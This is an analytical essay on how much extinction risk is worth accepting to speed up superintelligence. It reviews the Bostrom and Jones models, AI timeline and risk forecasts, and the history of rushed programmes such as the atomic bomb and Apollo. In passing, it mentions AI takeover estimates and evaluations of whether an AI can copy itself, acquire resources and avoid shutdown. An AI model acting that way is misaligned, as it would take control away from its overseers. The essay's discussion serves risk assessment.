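Judging by what people pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or about six times the average annual consumption of $40,000. The expected loss from using AI for one more year is 1 percent of the value of a year of life, or about 6 percent of a year's consumption, while the gain is 10 percent. So people should use it at first. As they become richer, they value life more highly relative to further consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

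When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value. Under log utility, a standard assumption, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of another dollar. People should then continue for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If doubling consumption cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If it cuts the value to an eighth, they should accept only a 2 percent risk.

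The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk, and estimates of that risk vary by far more than a factor of two. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1, the cost of using AI is 12 percent of a year's consumption. That is more than the 10 percent gain, so people should never start using it.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction when people adopt AI. It also includes two cases with larger benefits, one where AI makes consumption infinite and one where it halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking in each case.

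| Value of another dollar after consumption doubles | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 5% | 7% | 29% |
| An eighth | 2% | 3% | 27% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk, because consumption can improve a person's life only so much. Longer life raises it a great deal. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a risk of extinction are in the same units, since both concern the chance of being alive. He finds the assumption behind the 93 percent figure unappealing, and many economists prefer those in the lower rows. Under the lower rows' assumptions, someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not much longer lives should accept a risk of only a few percent.

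### Longer lives without superintelligence

If medicine could greatly extend life without superintelligence, there would be much less reason to accept a high risk. Bostrom agrees, and imagines people becoming confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because no more people would die during that wait than now die in less than ten years.

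He doubts that such a breakthrough will come quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then take time to reach most of the world. But he doesn't estimate how likely it is over the next few decades, which matters a lot to anyone who is 30 today. AI well short of superintelligence might help bring it about, and people could keep developing those systems while holding back the more dangerous ones.

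When Bostrom models the death rate as falling immediately to its post-superintelligence level, the best pause becomes longer, but not dramatically. One reason is that he still values each future year 3 percent less than the year before, so delay makes the benefits worth less even when few people are dying. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the best pause is considerably longer in cases where the risk is still high after the early burst of safety research.

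### Present and future people

The most common objection to Bostrom's paper is that it takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts future generations, whose lives extinction would prevent. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the narrow focus surprising because Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later, but he mentions his 2003 argument that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be right if they reduce existential risk.

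Almost everyone who will ever live can still benefit from superintelligence if it arrives in 50 years instead of now, but there will be no future people to benefit if it kills everyone. Someone who cares equally about all generations should therefore accept a far longer delay than those in Bostrom's tables.

Jones's model seems to contradict this. When he gives the future more weight and AI brings only wealth, even infinite wealth, the acceptable risk falls to between 1 and 3 percent in the more cautious cases. But when AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent, because all future generations would live twice as long. This result assumes that the only choice is between AI now and no AI at all. Jones acknowledges that waiting while safety work reduces the risk may be best, but his model leaves that option out. Waiting could give future generations the longer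 lives without the gamble. He also notes that his calculations treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the acceptable risk would be lower.

A defender of Bostrom can fairly answer that his analysis of living people's interests is relevant to real decisions, because voters and governments mostly care about people who are alive now. But many living people want humanity to continue after they die, and Häggström points out that the model leaves out this wish even though the people who hold it already exist. Bostrom does argue that a grandmother who wants to wait for her grandchildren's sake is roughly balanced by grandchildren who want to hurry for hers, but this argument covers only concern for relatives, not concern for humanity as a whole.

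Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept such odds. He expects that people asked what risk of extinction they would take for a chance to live to 1,000 would reject the question rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent. He cites no survey, and people's first reactions to strange gambles are not always a good guide to their interests. But a planner who overrode those reactions would be risking people's lives for a benefit they had not asked for.

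Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which he can advance the bold claim that humanity should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. The accusation is only partly fair. Bostrom states in the title and abstract that the paper concerns existing people, and in the conclusion he says he is not recommending any policy. But the surgery comparison and the nautical slogan are easy to repeat without those qualifications, and Häggström worries that policymakers will do so.

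### Consent

Häggström criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A surgeon asks the patient's permission, but a company that launches superintelligence would take the risk on behalf of everyone. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to consent would amount to a ban, so he suggests requiring the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Delay also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom reckons that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones likewise expects people with low incomes to be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. Giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch. But extinction is irreversible, while a majority that regrets a delay can end it.

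The averages in these models also don't show who receives the benefit. Suppose only half of humanity got the life-extending treatment and the rest kept their 40 years. The average remaining life after a successful launch would be 720 years, and the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model would fall only from 97 to 94 percent. At that level of risk, half the population would face a 94 percent chance of death for no extra years.

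## What forecasters expect, and how well they have done

Bostrom and Jones worked out how much risk would be acceptable, but neither measured how much risk there is, and every published figure for that is somebody's judgement. Forecasters have said a lot about how soon very capable AI will arrive and a fair amount about how dangerous it will be. The claim that AI can be developed both quickly and safely depends instead on how dangerous it will be if it arrives soon.

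### How soon

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, one of the largest surveys on the subject, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Katja Grace and her colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continues without major disruption. The combined answer was a 10 percent chance by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50 percent date at 2060.

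Other respondents were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50 percent date was 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement.

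In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. About half of the 169 participants were experts and half were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AGI at 1 percent by 2030, 21 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100.

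The institute now also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month. The panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), includes a scenario of rapid progress in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say at the end of 2030 that this scenario best matched reality.

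Members of the AI Futures Project expect much earlier dates, with medians for fully automated software engineering ranging from 2027 to 2030. They define this as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. If the takeoff from that point lasted 1.5 years, as in the group's example, AI would surpass top experts at nearly all mental work between about 2028 and 2032.

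### How risky

Grace and her colleagues also asked for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent, both with no time limit and for the next hundred years. In a third version, they asked only about extinction or disempowerment that results from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent.

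Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a higher probability to extinction through loss of control of AI than to extinction from AI by any cause, which is inconsistent because the first is one case of the second. Different people answered the two versions of the question, which may account for some of the gap, but the gap still shows how rough the estimates are. The averages ran from 14 to 19 percent because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Only about 15 percent of the researchers invited took part, so people with strong views about AI risk may be overrepresented.

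Participants in the 2022 tournament were less worried. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The organisers paid participants to persuade one another, but months of argument barely narrowed the gap.

In 2022, Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters with strong records, estimated a 25 percent chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. People still cite the figure, but it is mainly of historical interest because it predates ChatGPT and the same forecasters gave AGI only a 32 percent chance of arriving within twenty years.

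Several prominent researchers also gave warnings in 2026. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 percent or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano's statement is relevant here because it concerns the near term, although "meaningful" could refer to almost any probability.

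*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 survey, about 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and about 38 percent said faster. Opinion has probably shifted, though the questions were different. Someone could also favour slowing down whether they put the risk at 2 percent or 50 percent, so these answers don't show how large respondents think the risk is.

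### How risky if soon

Very few forecasters have estimated how the risk depends on the arrival date, and their overall estimates can't supply the answer. The overall risk is an average over early and late arrival:

P(catastrophe) = P(soon) × P(catastrophe, given soon) + P(later) × P(catastrophe, given later)

A forecaster might put the overall risk of catastrophe at 5 percent and the chance of early arrival at 10 percent. Her risk given early arrival is 5 percent if she thinks early and late arrival are equally dangerous, but 50 percent if she thinks all the danger comes from early arrival. Both views fit her answers, so a survey with questions only about the arrival date and the overall risk can't distinguish them.

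The 2022 paper on timelines and existential risk links the two through one writer's rough guess that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point.

The AI Futures Project's figures come closer to what is needed. It estimates a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover in a full-speed takeoff, and 40 percent if the government requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would produce the estimates needed to enforce the monthly risk limit.

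To get from 75 to 40 percent, the regime would have to remove nearly two thirds of the cumulative hazard. The regime would slow companies down, but it would also push them to use safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw a model caught misbehaving, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of speed. Some of the improvement might be possible without any delay.

The group offers these numbers "for the sake of example", as the conclusions of imaginary risk assessors. They illustrate how a risk limit would work, but they aren't survey results or measurements, and a model calibrated to the 75 percent figure is no better supported than the figure itself.

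### The record on AI progress

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who took the company heads' six-month predictions and allowed six to 18 months for them to come true would have done pretty well.

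| What was forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
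| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

The most striking error is in the last row, where the median answer from a survey of more than a thousand published AI researchers was off by almost three decades. Todd also did badly, giving the event a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent.

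Todd blames two mistakes for his own wrong forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If scores grow exponentially, going from 2 to 4 percent takes as long as going from 10 to 20, so AI can be only a few doublings away from solving a test on which it scores almost nothing.

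Todd's scoring is more likely to catch forecasts that were too slow than ones that were too fast. A forecast for the end of 2026 can be shown to be too slow as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but it can't be shown to be too fast until the year is over, so anyone scoring in October will find the slow errors first. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may yet turn out too high. The misses in mathematics are too large for this effect to explain, but it is a reason to doubt that all the errors run in one direction.

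Forecasters did better in other checks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. For simple computer tasks, the median was 60 percent and the result was 72.6. The only bad miss was a cybersecurity test, where forecasters were 20 points too low. Forecasts evidently depend a great deal on who makes them and when. Oddly, this group expected 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, while Todd, who was more bullish than most of his own panel, expected only 32 percent a year later.

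Earlier forecasts also did well. In 2016, AI Impacts' first survey asked 352 researchers to forecast 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the answers some six years later and judged them "just right". So researchers estimated the pace of progress reasonably well for several years and then greatly underestimated it, at least in mathematics. Their good record during steady progress is weak evidence that they will forecast well once progress speeds up.

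Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effects on economic output or employment by now, but they underestimated its abilities and, to a lesser extent, its sales. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that transformation lags behind invention, though it doesn't show how long the lag will last.

Forecasters are also too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90 percent confident would contain the right answer. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, he describes their answers to a question about how AI would rank in a programming contest. Anyone could have guaranteed being right by answering "0 to 100 percent", but the ranges people gave were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right whatever happened.

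### A sudden change in OpenAI's data

Forecasters who extend a trend need to know whether it has changed. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published relevant data on pretraining in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability p to the piece of text that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln p. For example, a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69. The average loss over a body of text is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better.

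OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. METR, the evaluation organisation, fitted two straight lines to the results. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown instead.

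One explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. Pachocki thinks it conceivable that AI will bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. A more mundane explanation comes from gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, who points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and that its president described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The kink in the graph would then come from a backlog of earlier research. gw doesn't insist that this is true, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

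The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. If gw is right about the backlog, it can clear only once, and anyone who extends the new line through 2027 will expect too much. If AI is doing more and more of the research, even the new line could be too slow. Thirteen models are not many for fitting two lines and the point where they meet, and data from 2027 will be far more informative than further argument about 2026.

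Some writers also doubt that loss is a good measure. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Loss misses those stages entirely, as Kaplan also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

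Two broader indexes of AI capability show no such break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing out more text before they answer, a difference that loss doesn't measure. For now, the loss data make a recent acceleration more likely, but they don't show how large it is or whether it will last.

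### Why catastrophe is harder to score

If someone gives each of a hundred events a 70 percent chance, about seventy should happen, so anyone can check the forecasts by counting. Benchmark results and revenue figures allow this kind of check every few months, but human extinction can happen at most once, and no one would be left to score the forecasts.

Survival so far is only weak evidence about which forecasters are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a year and another at 10 percent, and an observer starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. After five years without a catastrophe, the observer should give the first forecaster a 62 percent chance of being right. If both forecasters expect the danger to come only with the takeoff, surviving until then is no evidence for either. Surviving the takeoff would shift even odds between a forecast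 of 5 percent and one of 75 percent to about four to one in favor of the lower one. That would still leave room for doubt, and it would come too late to guide any decision.

The AI Futures Project's record on forecasting capability perhaps makes its 75 percent estimate for a takeover a little more believable. The group published a scenario called *AI 2027* that many readers thought wildly fast. Todd reports that, by the group's own count, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. This record shows that the group understands how AI companies work, and critics can no longer dismiss its concerns on the ground that such AI is decades away. But the group could forecast the pace by extending trends for which it had years of data. Whether AI systems take over depends on how they would behave once they were able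 to, and there is no trend line for that behavior.

The same caution applies to the superforecasters, who were badly wrong about the pace and also gave the lowest estimates of extinction. Their low estimates seem to depend mostly on what they expect AGI to do, and very little on when they expect it to arrive. They gave AGI a 75 percent chance by 2100 and extinction from AI a 0.38 percent chance. If extinction requires AGI, dividing the second figure by the first gives a risk of about 0.5 percent once AGI exists, though dividing medians is only a rough method. Even certainty that AGI is coming would therefore raise their estimate only from 0.38 to about 0.5 percent, unless they also think early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, which nobody asked them.

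Even the outcome being forecast is hard to define. The AI Futures Project notes that a takeover would probably happen in many steps, with AI gaining a little more power at each. A forecast could count a takeover as having happened when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's data centres, or when more than a billion people are dead. Early thresholds are more useful because governments might still be able to act, but people find it harder to agree on whether AI has crossed them.

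Forecasters could instead look for events in the next few years that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Together they searched for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts most. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Both groups expected the answer to one of the leading questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them.

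## Fast programmes of the past: bombs, reactors, spacecraft and vaccines

There is no record of AI catastrophes to count, but investigators have documented what went wrong when engineers rushed other dangerous technologies to meet a deadline. Four examples are nuclear weapons, the US Navy's first nuclear submarines, the Moon landing and vaccines against epidemics. Only the bomb project's scientists had reason to ask whether a single test could destroy the world.

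### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus by a neutron. The United States had a working bomb six and a half years later. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), the government spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three of those years as in the three before.

The project's leaders spent money to save time. A bomb could use either plutonium or uranium-235, a rare form of uranium that is very hard to separate from the common form. The leaders pursued both types of bomb at once, and built plants for several methods of separating the uranium without waiting to see which was best. The two types were ready within three days of each other. About two thirds of the money went on construction, and the whole programme cost as much as nine days of the American war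 effort.

The duplication also helped protect the project if one approach failed. In 1944, researchers found that plutonium from their reactors would start its chain reaction too early in a simple bomb that fired one piece of metal at another. They needed implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Colleagues had already begun studying implosion, so the plutonium work could continue.

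### Would a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to a small group in Berkeley that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released would heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the project's scientific director, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, worked through the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

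Teller and two colleagues set out the full calculation in a classified 1946 report, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) describe in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. It compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which X-rays carry energy away. Electrons in the hot air emit these X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can sustain itself only if fusion adds energy faster than the X-rays remove it. The three physicists called the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the "safety factor". If it is above 1, the reaction dies out.

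Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. For instance, they supposed that nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6.

The actual margin was much wider, because the figure of 1.6 applied to air at more than a hundred billion degrees, and a real bomb heats the air to only a few million. At lower temperatures the safety factor was in the thousands. The bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air more than a hundred metres across, or the energy would have leaked out. By the report's figures, the first bomb, tested in July 1945 under the name Trinity, had roughly a hundred million times too little energy to do this. In the early 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured how often nitrogen nuclei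 fuse, and found that they do so less often than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

The popular story that the project's leaders agreed on a maximum acceptable risk of destroying the world comes from an interview Compton gave to the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. In Horgan's version, Compton approved the test after calculating that the odds of a runaway reaction were slightly less than one in three million. In other accounts the figure is three in a million, nine times as high. Bethe later wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance at all of igniting the air.

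Bethe's version fits the physics better, because comparing two rates of energy flow gives a ratio, not a probability. The remaining risk is that the argument contains a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being seriously flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The risk is then 1 in 100,000, which is higher than either version of Compton's limit. To show that a risk is below three in a million, someone would have to be almost certain of the reasoning as well as the result.

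Ord criticises how the scientists checked their work. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people who badly wanted the bomb were judging whether it was safe to test. He suggests that the project could have asked a second team for an independent analysis, or told a group of scientists to make the strongest case against proceeding. Both would have been cheap compared with the rest of the programme. But if Teller had been right, stopping the American project would not have removed the danger, because a secret German test could have caused the same disaster.

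### Accidents with plutonium, and Castle Bravo

The bomb materials endangered the people working with them, though the atmosphere was never at risk. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to see how close he could bring it to a chain reaction. He dropped one onto the core, received a huge dose of radiation and died 25 days later. The following May his colleague Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold two halves of a metal shell apart around the same core. The screwdriver slipped, and Slotin died from the radiation nine days later.

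Japan had already announced its surrender when Daghlian had his accident, so neither man was working against the wartime deadline, but the laboratory was still using the hurried methods it had adopted to meet that deadline. After Slotin's death, the laboratory stopped doing these experiments by hand and had operators run them by remote control from about a quarter of a mile away.

American scientists made a much larger mistake with the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on it in January 1950, and they tested a bulky first device in November 1952. On 1 March 1954, they tested a more practical design, with solid fuel made from lithium, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected this test, called Castle Bravo, to produce an explosion equal to 5 million tons of TNT, but the explosion was three times as large.

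The fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the reaction produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers had counted on that reaction and assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium, would do nothing. But very fast neutrons can split lithium-7 too, which also produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord reports that the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

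Radioactive fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test reached several inhabited islands within hours and forced the emergency evacuation of three atolls. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official history of the test, reports that about 665 islanders received excessive radiation and that this was the only American nuclear test to cause prompt harm to civilians. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone declared by the US government. All 23 crew members fell ill, and one died six months later.

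Ord treats Castle Bravo as a reason to doubt the earlier calculation about the atmosphere. The same laboratory had spent longer on the Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then, yet it still overlooked an important lithium reaction. This is a good argument against trusting experts just because they are experts. It is less persuasive about the atmosphere itself, because the lithium error tripled the yield, while an overlooked reaction in air would have had to make up a shortfall of a factor of many millions. With a margin that large, the atmospheric conclusion could survive a mistake that would ruin a precise prediction of yield.

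### Rickover's submarines and the Army's SL-1

Captain Hyman Rickover took charge of the US Navy's reactor programme in 1949 and aimed to have a nuclear submarine at sea by January 1955. The *Nautilus* left port under nuclear power on 17 January of that year, the first time anyone had used a reactor to drive a vehicle.

Rickover saved time by building the submarine while he was still testing its engine. Workers laid the keel of the *Nautilus* in June 1952, nine months before the prototype reactor first sustained a chain reaction in the Idaho desert. He had the prototype built inside a section of submarine hull, with the machinery laid out as it would be at sea, so that his engineers would find practical problems on land. In June 1953 they planned to run it at full power for one day. Rickover kept it running for about four days, long enough to have crossed the Atlantic, although some of his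 engineers wanted to stop when equipment began to fail. He was willing to risk damaging the prototype to find out what might fail on a submarine with a crew aboard.

He also developed two kinds of reactor at once, one cooled by ordinary water under pressure and the other by liquid sodium. Water had a safety advantage because it sustains the chain reaction less well as it warms, so a rise in temperature tends to reduce the power. The sodium reactor went into a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, where it developed leaks. The Navy replaced it with a water reactor within a few years and used water reactors from then on.

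Four months before the *Nautilus* sailed, a small steam pipe burst during a test at the dock. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed a weaker type of pipe than the design required, and that the records didn't show where else it had done so. Rickover had the yard tear out all the suspect piping and replace it. He also personally interviewed the officers who would run his reactors, trained crews on working prototypes, and stationed representatives at shipyards and factories who reported directly to him. He ran the programme until 1982, so he remained accountable for decisions he had made thirty years earlier.

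The US Navy says it has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone. The Navy is reporting on itself, and much of the detail is secret. If the true accident rate were 1 in 2,300 per reactor-year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no accidents in 7,000 reactor-years. So the record, if accurate, rules out a high accident rate, but it can't quite establish that naval reactors meet the goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year that American regulators set for core damage in civilian plants.

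A submarine with a good reactor could still be unsafe. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a seawater pipe had probably failed and the reactor had then shut down, leaving the submarine without enough power to surface. The Navy responded with a strict inspection programme for everything that keeps water out of a hull.

The Army had its own reactor programme, which aimed to supply heat and electricity to remote bases. One of its small reactors, SL-1, had been running since 1958 at the same testing station in Idaho as Rickover's prototype. On the night of 3 January 1961 three servicemen were reconnecting the mechanisms that moved its control rods, which absorb neutrons and so hold back the chain reaction. The work required lifting the central rod by hand about four inches, but one of the men lifted it about twenty. Within a few thousandths of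 a second the reactor's power rose to thousands of times its normal level. The water in the core flashed to steam and threw the reactor vessel about nine feet upwards, and all three men died.

Investigators never found out why he lifted the rod so far. It may have been stuck and then come loose, since SL-1's rods had stuck many times before. But the worst fault was in the design, which let one person start the reactor by pulling out a single rod. Strips of neutron-absorbing material in the core had also been deteriorating for months, reducing the safety margin, and the operators kept the reactor running even though they knew this. No engineer was supervising the crew that night. Designers later adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most important rod fully removed.

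Haste explains little of the difference between the two programmes. The Army was in no more of a hurry than the Navy, and SL-1 had been running for over two years when the accident happened during routine maintenance. The Army lacked someone with the authority and the inclination to shut down a reactor that was getting worse. The remote site limited the damage, as most of the radioactive material stayed in or near the building. A severe accident on a submarine in port could have contaminated a city, but even that disaster would have been local.

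### Apollo

In May 1961, President Kennedy proposed that the United States land a person on the Moon before the end of the decade. At that point one American had been to space, on a fifteen-minute flight.

NASA's biggest shortcut was to test the parts of its Moon rocket, the Saturn V, together. Engineers had intended to fly the first of its three stages alone, then add the second, and then the third. In 1963 George Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, decided that the first flight would include all three stages and a spacecraft. This might make a failure harder to explain, but a success would save several flights. The rocket flew well in November 1967. On its second flight, the following April, it shook violently and two engines shut down early. NASA tested fixes on the ground and put three astronauts on the third flight, which went around the Moon in December 1968.

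NASA relied little on calculated probabilities during Apollo. Will Willoughby, the programme's head of reliability and safety, later recalled that an early General Electric estimate put the chance of landing people and returning them safely below 5 percent. NASA's leaders thought publishing such a number would do irreparable harm, and the agency instead had engineers list the ways each part could fail, add backups and test components heavily. Six of the seven attempted landings succeeded and all seven crews came home. The estimate was probably far too pessimistic, though it was for an early design, and engineers spent years removing the faults that made such designs dangerous.

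NASA missed a fire hazard in a ground test. On 27 January 1967 Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a countdown in a sealed spacecraft on the launch pad. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure, and many ordinary materials burn fiercely in those conditions. A fire started, probably from damaged wiring, and spread across nylon netting and other flammable items. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and all three men died.

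NASA's review board found that the agency had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket contained no fuel. No fire or medical crew was standing by. American astronauts had flown sixteen times in cabins filled with pure oxygen, and those successes had made a serious danger seem normal. The Soviet Union had lost a trainee cosmonaut to a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber in 1961 but kept his death secret for 25 years, so American engineers could not learn from it.

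After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA sent no crew into space for more than twenty months. Engineers designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced flammable materials, protected the wiring and added nitrogen to the cabin air at launch. Meanwhile, NASA flew the Saturn V and the lunar lander without crews, so the programme lost less time than it might have. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

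NASA had strong reasons to carry out the redesign despite the pressure of the deadline. Three widely publicised deaths had threatened the whole programme, and a second fire would probably have ended it. The dangers fell mainly on volunteers who understood the work. The worst plausible accident, an explosion of the fully fuelled rocket, would have killed the crew and wrecked the launch site.

### Vaccines

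Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and the US drug regulator authorised the first vaccine against it on 11 December. New vaccines had usually taken many years. The American government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, started in May 2020 and supported six vaccines based on three technologies, in case some failed.

Most of the time saved came from doing things simultaneously. Normally a company finishes one stage of trials before planning the next, and builds factories only when it knows the vaccine works. Under Warp Speed the trial stages overlapped, and the government paid companies to manufacture vaccines that it might have to throw away. Pfizer paid for its own development but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. It also helped that researchers had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the new messenger-RNA technology.

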